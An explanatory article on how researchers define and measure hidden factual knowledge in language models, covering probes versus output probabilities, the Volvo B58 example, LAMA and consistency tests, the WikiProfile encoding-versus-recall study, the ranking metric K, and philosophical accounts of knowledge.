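# Defining and measuring hidden knowledge in language models

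## What must be decided before saying that a model knows a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to store many facts. Hidden knowledge is factual knowledge that researchers detect in the model's internal computations but not in its outputs. If a model has a lot of it, finding a way to bring out the unused facts could improve the model's answers, but the model could also reveal unwanted facts, such as private information. How much hidden knowledge researchers find depends heavily on what they count as knowing.

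In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus and the right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. They then scored the same answers with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and was trained on other questions. "Volvo Buses" scored highest, followed by "Volvo", with every variant of BMW lower down.

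Gemma 2 has hidden knowledge of this fact if its internal computations contain the information needed to tell the bus maker from the engine maker, but its answer does not reflect that information. One example cannot prove this. Both correct answers repeat a word from the question, and a classifier that simply gave higher scores to answers with that repetition would produce the same ranking.

### How a model produces an answer

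A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, which is the text a user or program supplies, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A decoding method then turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable answer. Suppose that "John" has probability 0.4 as the first token and "Mary" 0.3, that no surname after "John" gets more than 0.3, and that one surname after "Mary" gets 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "John" and produces a full name with a probability of at most 0.12, although a name starting with "Mary" has probability 0.27. Sampling instead draws each token at random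 according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has rescaled them. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, higher values make unlikely tokens come up more often, and values near 0 make sampling behave almost like greedy decoding. Gekhman and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 to see what the model would plausibly say, and at 2 when they wanted wrong answers to questions that it normally gets right.

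A language model turns a prompt into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state, and the model derives the probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. The classifier in the Volvo case takes a hidden state as input, and researchers call this kind of classifier a probe.

Tests of factual knowledge are usually closed-book, meaning that the model must answer from its parameters, without documents or a search tool. Researchers often write the facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses). The public database Wikidata holds facts in this form, and a template for each relation turns them into questions. The object in the dataset is the gold answer.

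### The choices behind any measure

According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common definition is that a model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. Applying this definition requires choosing the question, reading an answer from the model and judging whether it is correct.

The choice of facts affects the result. Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it has one clear level of detail. Capitals are too easy to guess, since there are only about 200. Locations lack a single level of detail, because a city, a state and a country may all be right. Five relations met both criteria, and the study used four: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. This filtering makes a correct answer better evidence of knowledge, but it limits the findings to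 about 1,700 rather obscure questions. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that no benchmark can reveal knowledge outside its scope, and studies the alternative of prompting a model recursively with open-ended requests and storing the facts it returns.

Invented facts allow tighter control over guessing because researchers can calculate exactly how well a model could do by guessing, which they can't do for real facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of fictitious people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. If a model has learned only how common each value is, its prediction error can't fall below the entropy of the attribute values. A lower error shows that the model has knowledge of individuals.

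Whether a model gives the right answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues proposed crediting a model with a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as stored information abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training, so they test each fictitious person only with sentence templates that training never used for that person. The definition in *Inside-Out* averages over all phrasings of a question, but the experiments use one phrasing per fact because more would have required too much computation.

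Whether a model knows a fact may depend on the task as well as the phrasing. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that a fact a model acquires on one task often fails to appear on others during training, and that different tasks rely on different subsets of parameters for the same fact. If this holds generally, we can't say whether a model knows a fact without specifying the task.

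Another decision is which wrong answers, or distractors, to compare the right answer with. If the candidate set for the B58 question contains only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", every score that Gekhman and colleagues tried ranks "Volvo" first and no hidden knowledge appears. When "BMW" is added, the scores disagree and hidden knowledge appears. A question about someone's spouse has some eight billion possible answers, almost all of them trivially wrong, so the researchers took their candidates from the model's own samples. They added the gold answer by hand when the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions on average.

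A scoring function uses the model to assign a number to a question and a candidate answer. An external score uses only output probabilities or generated text, while an internal score can also use hidden states. Hidden knowledge is measured as the knowledge that an internal score detects beyond what an external score does, so a poor external score inflates it. For example, Gemma 2 is very unlikely to generate the answer "Volvo Buses", yet when the prompt proposes that answer and asks whether it is correct, the probability of "correct" is 0.980. The wrong answer "BMW Group" gets the same probability. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already present in the raw scores used to compute output probabilities.

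The scores must still be turned into a verdict. The probe's highest score was 0.465, for the right answer, "Volvo Buses". The model therefore does perfectly if only the ranking of candidates counts, but if an answer must score above 0.5 to be accepted, the probe rejected every candidate, including the right one. The verdict can also be a category instead of a number. *KScope* (2025) sorts the set of answers that a model supports into five cases: only the right answer, only one wrong answer, several answers including the right one, several without it, and all the options, which counts as absent knowledge. Plain accuracy would not distinguish absent knowledge from support for a single wrong answer.

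Last, researchers must decide which answers count as correct. The simplest method is to require an exact match with the gold answer, but this marks "Volvo" as wrong on the B58 question. Gekhman and colleagues used a second language model, Qwen2.5 14B, as a judge and checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. On the spouse questions, exact matching accepted 669 answers and the judge accepted another 2,887, about 95% of which were correct, based on the hand-checked sample. Exact matching therefore missed about four in five correct answers, yet its accuracy was 99% because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by about 60 to 1. The judge also makes mistakes. On the manufacturer questions, roughly 9% of the answers that count as correct under its labels are wrong, and a single wrong label can change the result of an all-or-nothing measure.

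### What philosophers require for knowledge

These choices don't address the older question of what knowledge is. The traditional analysis holds that a person knows something when it is true, the person believes it and the belief is justified. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance. In cases that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, a justified belief turns out true by luck. Colin Radford challenged the belief condition with the example of a quiz-taker who gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death while convinced that he is guessing. Radford held that the man knows the year because he also gets most of the other questions right.

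Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and restated each as a condition that a model must meet. They defined "belief" as high confidence in a proposition relative to its alternatives. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with everyday versions of the definitions. The table counts 4 and 5 as "agree" and 1 and 2 as "disagree".

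| Knowledge is | Condition on a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief within a coherent system | The proposition is true; the model is confident of it and of all that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | True, confident, and with a rationale that people can at least partly inspect | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
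| A basic state that no analysis can break down | The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Belief that arises from intellectual virtue | True, confident, and only truthfulness causes the confidence | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Belief that helps to predict correctly | The coherence condition, with probability in place of certainty and for relevant consequences only | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

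A model can know a fact under one definition and not under another. Fierro and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the coherence definition the model does not know that they are. Under the predictive definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. It also meets the justification definition, because it gave a sound explanation when asked to explain step by step, although an explanation produced on request may not be what caused the original answer. The coherence definition seems too strict even for people, since few have checked everything that follows from what they believe.

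The two conditions that both groups liked best, justification and virtue, are also hard to test. Testing for virtue would require distinguishing recall from guessing inside the model, and Fierro and colleagues call how to test for it an open question. Most studies that claim to measure knowledge test only whether the model gives the true answer, which according to Fierro and colleagues is not enough to meet even the coherence and predictive definitions.

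The survey was small, with 105 volunteers from mailing lists and research groups. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists, so one computer scientist's answer changes that group's percentages by more than two points. Respondents rated sentences about a scientist who establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and never saw the conditions for a model. The word "useful" in the everyday version of the predictive definition may have lowered its ratings. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes.

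Four of the five definitions require belief, and looking inside a model does not obviously show that it has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects the argument that models must have beliefs because they answer correctly, and therefore know things, and knowledge is a kind of belief. It objects that a state can represent something without being a belief about it, since belief is the kind of state whose standard of correctness is truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, and allows that perhaps nothing inside a language model meets them. A probe that picks out the right answer shows that a hidden state carries information about correctness, which is a weaker claim than that the model believes the answer.

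### What a working definition settles

Gekhman and colleagues avoid this dispute with an operational definition, which specifies how to measure knowledge. Under their definition, a model knows a fact, relative to a scoring function, to the degree that the function ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. This does not depend on justification or on related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as the capital of France also places Paris in France. The closest idea in philosophy is probably the weak sense of "know", in which a teacher counts students as knowing the capital of Austria if they answer "Vienna".

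The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it. He considered length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light to be strictly two concepts, which could share a name only if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both applied. Philosophers now mostly regard the full doctrine as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). His rule about names is still good advice. Output probabilities and probe scores both apply to the B58 question and they disagree, so "internal knowledge" and "external knowledge" need to stay separate terms.

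Anyone who thinks that knowledge is more than a procedure will ask whether the procedure captures it. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes one way to check this, which is to see whether a test's results correlate with those of tests for similar phenomena, and only with those. A high score for "Volvo Buses" would be stronger evidence of knowledge if the model also did well on related facts about the bus. But even someone who denies that a language model can know anything can accept the B58 result, because the result is only that the probe ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" and the output probabilities rank it below.

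## Testing knowledge by the answers a model gives

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and check the answer. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark, and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The best model they tested was BERT-large, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words. It ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on facts from Wikidata, averaged over 41 relations.

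### One correct answer

Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the relation's most frequent answer scored 22.0% overall. For relations in which both sides can have several partners, such as which countries share a border, BERT-large scored 24.3%, and the baseline scored 22.0%. For one-to-one relations such as capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5%, and the baseline scored 1.8%. A right answer about a capital is therefore much better evidence of knowledge than a right answer about a border.

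Petroni and colleagues also warn that BERT may have learned only which words tend to occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested this by negating the LAMA sentences and found that models tend to produce both a fact and its negation. If a model writes "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", the first answer is weak evidence that it knows anything about birds. Other researchers responded to the guessing problem by removing the easy questions from LAMA, leaving what *CoLAKE* (2020) calls a "more factual" subset.

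Scoring a single answer can also underestimate a model's knowledge. BERT-large completed "Gordon Scholes is a member of the __ political party" with "Labour", but the gold answer was "Labor". It gave the English bulldog as a subclass of "dogs", but the gold answer was "dog". For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, although their log probabilities were the same to one decimal place. Across all the Wikidata facts, the correct word was among the model's top ten predictions about 60% of the time.

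Some sentence templates also worked better than others, so Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) takes the same view and reports that more varied prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. But guessing can raise a score even as bad wording lowers it, so the score isn't really a bound in either direction. Trying more prompts and accepting any success also gives guesses more chances to succeed. If researchers train the prompt, the training may supply the answer.

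### The same answer in every wording

A stricter test is to ask for the same fact in several ways. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, about nine per relation. They defined consistency as the percentage of pairs of patterns for which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, and measured it on 31 relations that allow only one right answer. The models could choose only from answers that occur for the relation, which made the task easier than LAMA.

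BERT-large was right on 48.1% of facts with LAMA's original pattern, on 65.7% with at least one pattern, and on 29.5% with every pattern. The share of facts it "knows" therefore more than doubles if it only has to be right with one pattern instead of all of them. Its consistency was 61.1% overall, ranging from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. For example, it correctly answered Amsterdam when asked where Adriaan Pauw was born, but answered Madagascar when the sentence said that he "is native to" a place and Luxembourg when it called him "a __-born person". The patterns may explain some of this inconsistency, since "native to" arguably suits a country better than a city.

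Requiring the same answer in every wording doesn't eliminate lucky guesses. A baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation is right in every wording for 23.1% of facts, because its answer depends only on the relation and doesn't change when the sentence is reworded. BERT-large beats this baseline by only 6.4 points, and RoBERTa-base, a related model, falls below it at 16.4%.

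The strict test also seems to reject facts that a model has stored. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT-base further on three relations so that it would answer consistently, then tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The extra training didn't cover the tested relations, so BERT-base had probably already stored some of these facts but failed to produce them reliably.

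### Separating storage from recall

If a model answers wrongly, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for storage and retrieval separately. For each question they sample eight answers at temperature 1, and another language model grades them. The question's grade is

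g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

leaving out answers that are only partly right or that neither confirm nor contradict the gold answer. The model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. Their three main terms are defined as follows:

- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the answer.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes all four of a set of questions asked without that text.
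- A model **recalls** a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. The first encoding task gives the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia page, which names the three other founders, and stops after "along with bassist". The second gives the same background but ends with a question about the bassist, because chat models are trained to answer questions and may continue an unfinished text with something other than his name.

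The four knowledge questions omit the background. Two are direct, asking for the bassist given the band, and two are reverse, asking for the band given the bassist. In each direction, one question is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is conversational. Multiple-choice versions of these four bring the total to ten questions per fact.

Calderon and colleagues ask the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. They always test encoding without thinking, because a model might otherwise work out an answer it hasn't stored.

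Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used Google Search to check them for other possible answers. The researchers then reviewed the facts on which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 bad ones. They also checked 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong and found errors in three, so faulty questions probably explain only a small part of the failures described below.

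The 13 models tested produced about 4.5 million answers. The table shows how the facts divide into five profiles for five of the models. The Gemma 3 models are small open-weight models from Google, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
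| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts, but they fail to recall 26% and 34% without thinking, and 11% and 12% with it. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encodes only 92%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models is now recall rather than storage.

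The definitions create part of this gap, because a fact needs one pass out of two to count as encoded but four out of four to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if the Wikipedia text gave it no help. Real results are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but it is visible in GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 passes both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. If only direct questions counted, its recall gap would be 17% of encoded facts instead of 35%.

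Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger improves storage more than recall, since recall failures remain common in the larger Gemma models. But a larger model encodes more facts, so there are more it could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that a model directly recalls rises greatly with size, from about 6% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma to 24% in the 4-billion model, 37% in the 12-billion model and 47% in the 27-billion model.

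Wording mattered less than it did for BERT. Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons between the two wordings and found no significant difference in overall success rates. But a model can have the same success rate with both wordings while failing on different facts, so this result doesn't show that modern models are consistent in the sense that Elazar and colleagues measured.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

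Recall was worse for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data, and compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Because the gap is 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, they conclude that the difficulty with rare facts is now mostly in recalling them.

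This depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. Encoding failures rise elevenfold, from 0.5% to 5.5%, while recall failures rise 2.4-fold, from 15.4% to 36.7%. Scores close to 100% leave little room for a large gap in points. The numbers do support the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro stores most of the rare facts in this benchmark but fails to recall many of them. Even the rare facts come from Wikipedia, which is probably well represented in training data, so the results could be quite different for facts found only in obscure sources.

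Reverse questions were also harder for almost every model. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had named this pattern the reversal curse, after finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". But in the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the same study, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse is a recall problem, because models can recognise the answer when they see it.

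A model could also do well on multiple-choice questions with the link stored in only one direction. The prompt lists the candidate bands, so a model that can only get from a band to its bassist could still find the right option by going through them. The wrong options may also be too easy to rule out. In the Love and Money example, one wrong option is Friends Again, which can be eliminated because the question asks for a band formed by *former* members of Friends Again.

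### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but did not recall without thinking. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking raised recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct questions, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

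Thinking could raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, just by making the answers more varied. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting the questions that a model answers correctly almost every time. Thinking increased that number in most of the models trained to think, which more variety alone would not do. The number fell in the three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, so variety is the likelier explanation for those models.

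Thinking could also let a model work out the answer from other facts. A model that hasn't stored where the band Oasis first played might infer that it was the Boardwalk, because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. The researchers think retrieval is the better explanation, since their facts don't require several steps and thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that models did not encode. That comparison uses few facts for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts and recovered about six of them. It couldn't produce those 40 even when given a full passage, so they would probably be harder to recover by any method.

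### Clues in the passage

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model has stored a fact if it can complete the passage. But a passage can help a model either recall a stored fact or guess it from clues. In one example from the study's grading instructions, a passage about Nova Scotia reads "although the province is almost surrounded by water, the climate is closer to". A reader who has never heard of Nova Scotia could answer "continental". By contrast, nobody could work out from the names of three bandmates that the bassist was called Bobby Paterson.

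Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against guessing:

- They cut off each passage before the answer and required that the answer not appear earlier in it.
- They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject blanks that are easy to guess, such as the country in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, __". Its further checks for a unique, stable and difficult answer kept only 36% of the 33,709 candidates.
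- They turned thinking off.

These precautions make guessing and inference less likely but don't rule them out. The filter relied on a language model to judge what is guessable, and its instructions were sometimes lenient. They give "tennis player" as an example of an excellent blank for "Liam Tarquin Broady is a British professional __", although plenty of people could guess it. With thinking turned off, a model can't write out an inference, but it can still use clues without doing so. The researchers report that a model almost never knows a fact with thinking off but fails to encode it (under 0.5% of cases). This suggests that the encoding tasks miss few of the facts that models can readily recall, but it doesn't show how many facts the tasks wrongly count as encoded.

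Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14.3% of the facts, which is better evidence that the passages don't simply reveal the answers. A stronger model could still make better use of the clues in them.

A direct test would use passages about things the model cannot have seen, such as invented people or events after its training data ends, so any success would have to come from guessing. Calderon and colleagues report no such test, but some fairly recent facts in WikiProfile might make one possible, such as the loan of a fossil called Apex to a New York museum in December 2024. Fierro and colleagues describe a related check, in which researchers discarded facts that a model could predict even without critical parts of the input.

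Suppose a model always completes a passage correctly when it has stored the fact, and guesses correctly half the time when it hasn't. GPT-5's encoding score of 95.3% would then mean that it has stored 91% of the facts, and Gemma 3 27B's score of 76.4% would mean that it has stored 53%. The claim that the strongest models store most of these facts is therefore fairly safe, but guessing could make the encoding scores of weaker models much too high.

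### What answers alone can show

This approach needs only a model's answers, so outside researchers can use it on models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They can't train probes on these models' hidden states, because the companies don't release the weights or training data. Running WikiProfile costs about $500 per frontier model. The results may also suggest what to fix, since a model that hasn't stored a fact needs more data or capacity, while one that has stored it but can't recall it may need different training after the initial stage, or more thinking.

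However, encoding and knowledge are both external measures, so the gap between them reflects the difference between a prompt with a lot of help and one with very little, not hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of what other researchers call hidden knowledge may be facts that a model would state if given the right context. One could test this for the Volvo B58 by giving Gemma 2 a passage about the bus and seeing whether it writes "Volvo Buses". If it did, an external test would have found the same fact as the probe.

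If it didn't, the B58 fact would count as an encoding failure, even though the probe ranks the right answer first. The method can't distinguish a fact that the model lacks from one that none of the chosen prompts brings out. It also discards information about near misses. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%, it will usually fail the question and get the same grade as a model that would never have produced the right answer.

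## Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues score a set of candidate answers to the same question and count how often a correct one scores higher than a wrong one. A model that ranks the right answer second still gets credit for placing it above the rest. The method also tests whether a model recognises different names for the right answer. A model that accepts "NYC" as the location of the Empire State Building but rejects "New York City" arguably doesn't fully know where the building is.

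### How the definition works

For a triple such as (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses), the definition specifies four sets:

- **Q** contains every way of asking the question, such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" and all its rewordings.
- **Ã** contains every plausible answer, meaning every name of everything of the right type. Here that is every name of every company.
- **A** contains the correct answers in Ã, which are all the names for Volvo Buses.
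- **Ω** contains every pair made of one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer.

A scoring function S gives a number to each combination of question and answer. For one phrasing q,

K_q = (pairs in Ω where S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (all pairs in Ω).

K is the average over phrasings:

K = (sum of K_q over all phrasings in Q) / (number of phrasings in Q).

Finally, K* is 1 if K = 1, meaning that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one in every phrasing, and 0 otherwise. The experiments use one phrasing per fact, which makes K* = 1 easier to achieve than under the full definition.

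K measures knowledge relative to a scoring function because different ways of scoring the same answers can disagree, as they do for the B58. Gekhman and colleagues can then compare scoring functions on the same candidates and labels, so any difference in K comes from the scoring function. If the function has trained parameters, as a probe does, its training data must not include the fact being tested. Otherwise K could measure what the probe learned in training instead of knowledge already in the model.

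K depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change K, so researchers can use it to compare functions that score on different scales. The drawback is that K gives the same credit whether a correct answer outscores a wrong one by a little or a lot.

### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

For the B58 question, Gekhman and colleagues list two correct and four wrong candidates, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The table shows Gemma 2's scores under three external scoring functions and one internal function, the probe.

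| Candidate | Label | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Correct | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Correct | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
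| Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pairs won by "Volvo" | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |
| **K*** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the plain probability, "Volvo" ranks below only "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" has the lowest score of all six answers. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so one more pair is ranked incorrectly. P(True), the probability that the model judges a proposed answer correct, ranks "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer except "BMW Group", and "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". The probe ranks both correct answers above every wrong one, but "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

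### Ties

"Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" have the same P(True) score. The formula requires the correct answer to score strictly higher, so this tie counts as a failure. If ties earned half credit, K for P(True) would be 5.5/8, or about 0.69.

Ties raise the same issue in link prediction, the task of filling in missing facts in a database. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) points out that if ties go to the right answer, a model that gives every candidate the same score gets a perfect score. The strict inequality prevents this by giving such a model a K of 0. But a model that scores candidates at random is no more informative, and its K averages 0.5. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) says it may be unfair to rank the right answer last among tied candidates, and recommends placing it at random among them, which gives half credit on average.

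The strict rule is defensible because a model that scores a right and a wrong answer equally hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. But P(True) gives four of the six candidates more than 0.9, and scores bunched near 1 are probably more likely to tie than a probe's scores. If so, counting ties as failures lowers measured external knowledge more than internal knowledge and makes the gap between them look larger.

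### What a random score would achieve

If a function scores the candidates at random and never produces a tie, the correct answer in each pair is equally likely to score higher or lower than the wrong one. The average K is therefore 0.5, however many candidates there are.

The chance level for K* depends on the number of candidates. On the B58 question, K* is 1 only if the two correct answers rank above the four wrong ones. A random score is equally likely to put any of the 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible pairs on top, so it succeeds 1 time in 15. With one correct answer and one wrong one, it would succeed half the time, and with one correct answer and 99 wrong ones, 1 time in 100.

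A single question is therefore weak evidence. Six of the 15 possible outcomes give a K of at least 0.625, so a random score would do at least as well as P(True) on this question 40% of the time. The probe's perfect ranking is also less impressive than a 1 in 15 chance suggests, because the six candidates name only three companies. A function that gave similar scores to all the names of one company would put Volvo on top one time in three if it ordered the companies at random. Averaging over about 1,700 questions removes much of this noise.

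### How easy wrong answers raise K

The value of K also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. If a model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.7 and the right answer, "Volvo", 0.01, and these are the only candidates, K is 0. If we add nine companies that obviously don't make buses, such as Nestlé and Sony, each with a probability below 0.01, "Volvo" ranks above the wrong answer in nine of the ten pairs. K rises to 0.9, although the model still gives "BMW" 70 times the probability of "Volvo".

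K* stays at 0 in this example because adding a wrong answer cannot turn a failed ranking into a perfect one. K* depends only on whether every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. This makes it harder to inflate with easy distractors but more sensitive to labeling mistakes.

If the wrong answers were companies chosen at random, most would be easy to rule out. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) distinguishes tests that rank all candidates from tests that rank a random sample of them, and warns that a method tailored to the random sample will perform poorly in any realistic setting.

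### Building the candidate set

To approximate Ã, Gekhman and colleagues combine the model's greedy answer with its 1,000 samples and count each distinct answer once. This is a good way to find tempting wrong answers such as "BMW". The later samples add little. On author questions put to Mistral 7B, one of the three models in the study, the last 200 added only 0.003 to the share of the model's total probability that these answers cover.

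However, this method makes the distractors especially hard for scores based on output probability. The model is likely to sample a wrong answer only if it gives that answer a fairly high probability, so the candidate set leaves out most of the wrong answers that are much less probable than a correct one. That may be why the two probability scores fall below the chance level of 0.5 on the B58 question. The same distractors need not be hard for the probe. "Volvo Cars", a separate company, might be, and it would test whether the probe can identify the bus maker or just prefers answers that repeat "Volvo" from the question. The researchers removed questions that contain the gold answer, but they kept the B58 question because it contains only "Volvo" and not the full answer, "Volvo Buses".

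For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, and K would be 0 under every scoring function if the researchers had not added the gold answer by hand. Adding it lets them test whether the model can recognise an answer that it doesn't produce, but also introduces bias. The model almost never generates the added answer, so that answer will usually get a low probability score. It is also written in the style of the database rather than the model, and a scoring function could pick up on style instead of correctness.

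At the other extreme, the model got every sample right on about 8% of questions. These questions have no pairs to compare, so the researchers dropped them, though they note that one could set K to 1 instead. Dropping them lowers the average K for every scoring function, because the model probably knows these questions well.

### Labelling the candidates

If a candidate doesn't exactly match the gold answer, the judge model labels it by following a fixed series of steps. For a spouse question, it checks that the gold answer and the candidate are both people, determines whether they are the same person, and double-checks any rejection.

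The table compares the judge with exact matching, using estimates from the hand-checked sample. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the method accepts.

| Relation | Judge: precision | Judge: recall | Exact match: precision | Exact match: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Author | 94.0% | 100% | 100% | 35.0% |
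| Manufacturer | 90.8% | 100% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.6% |

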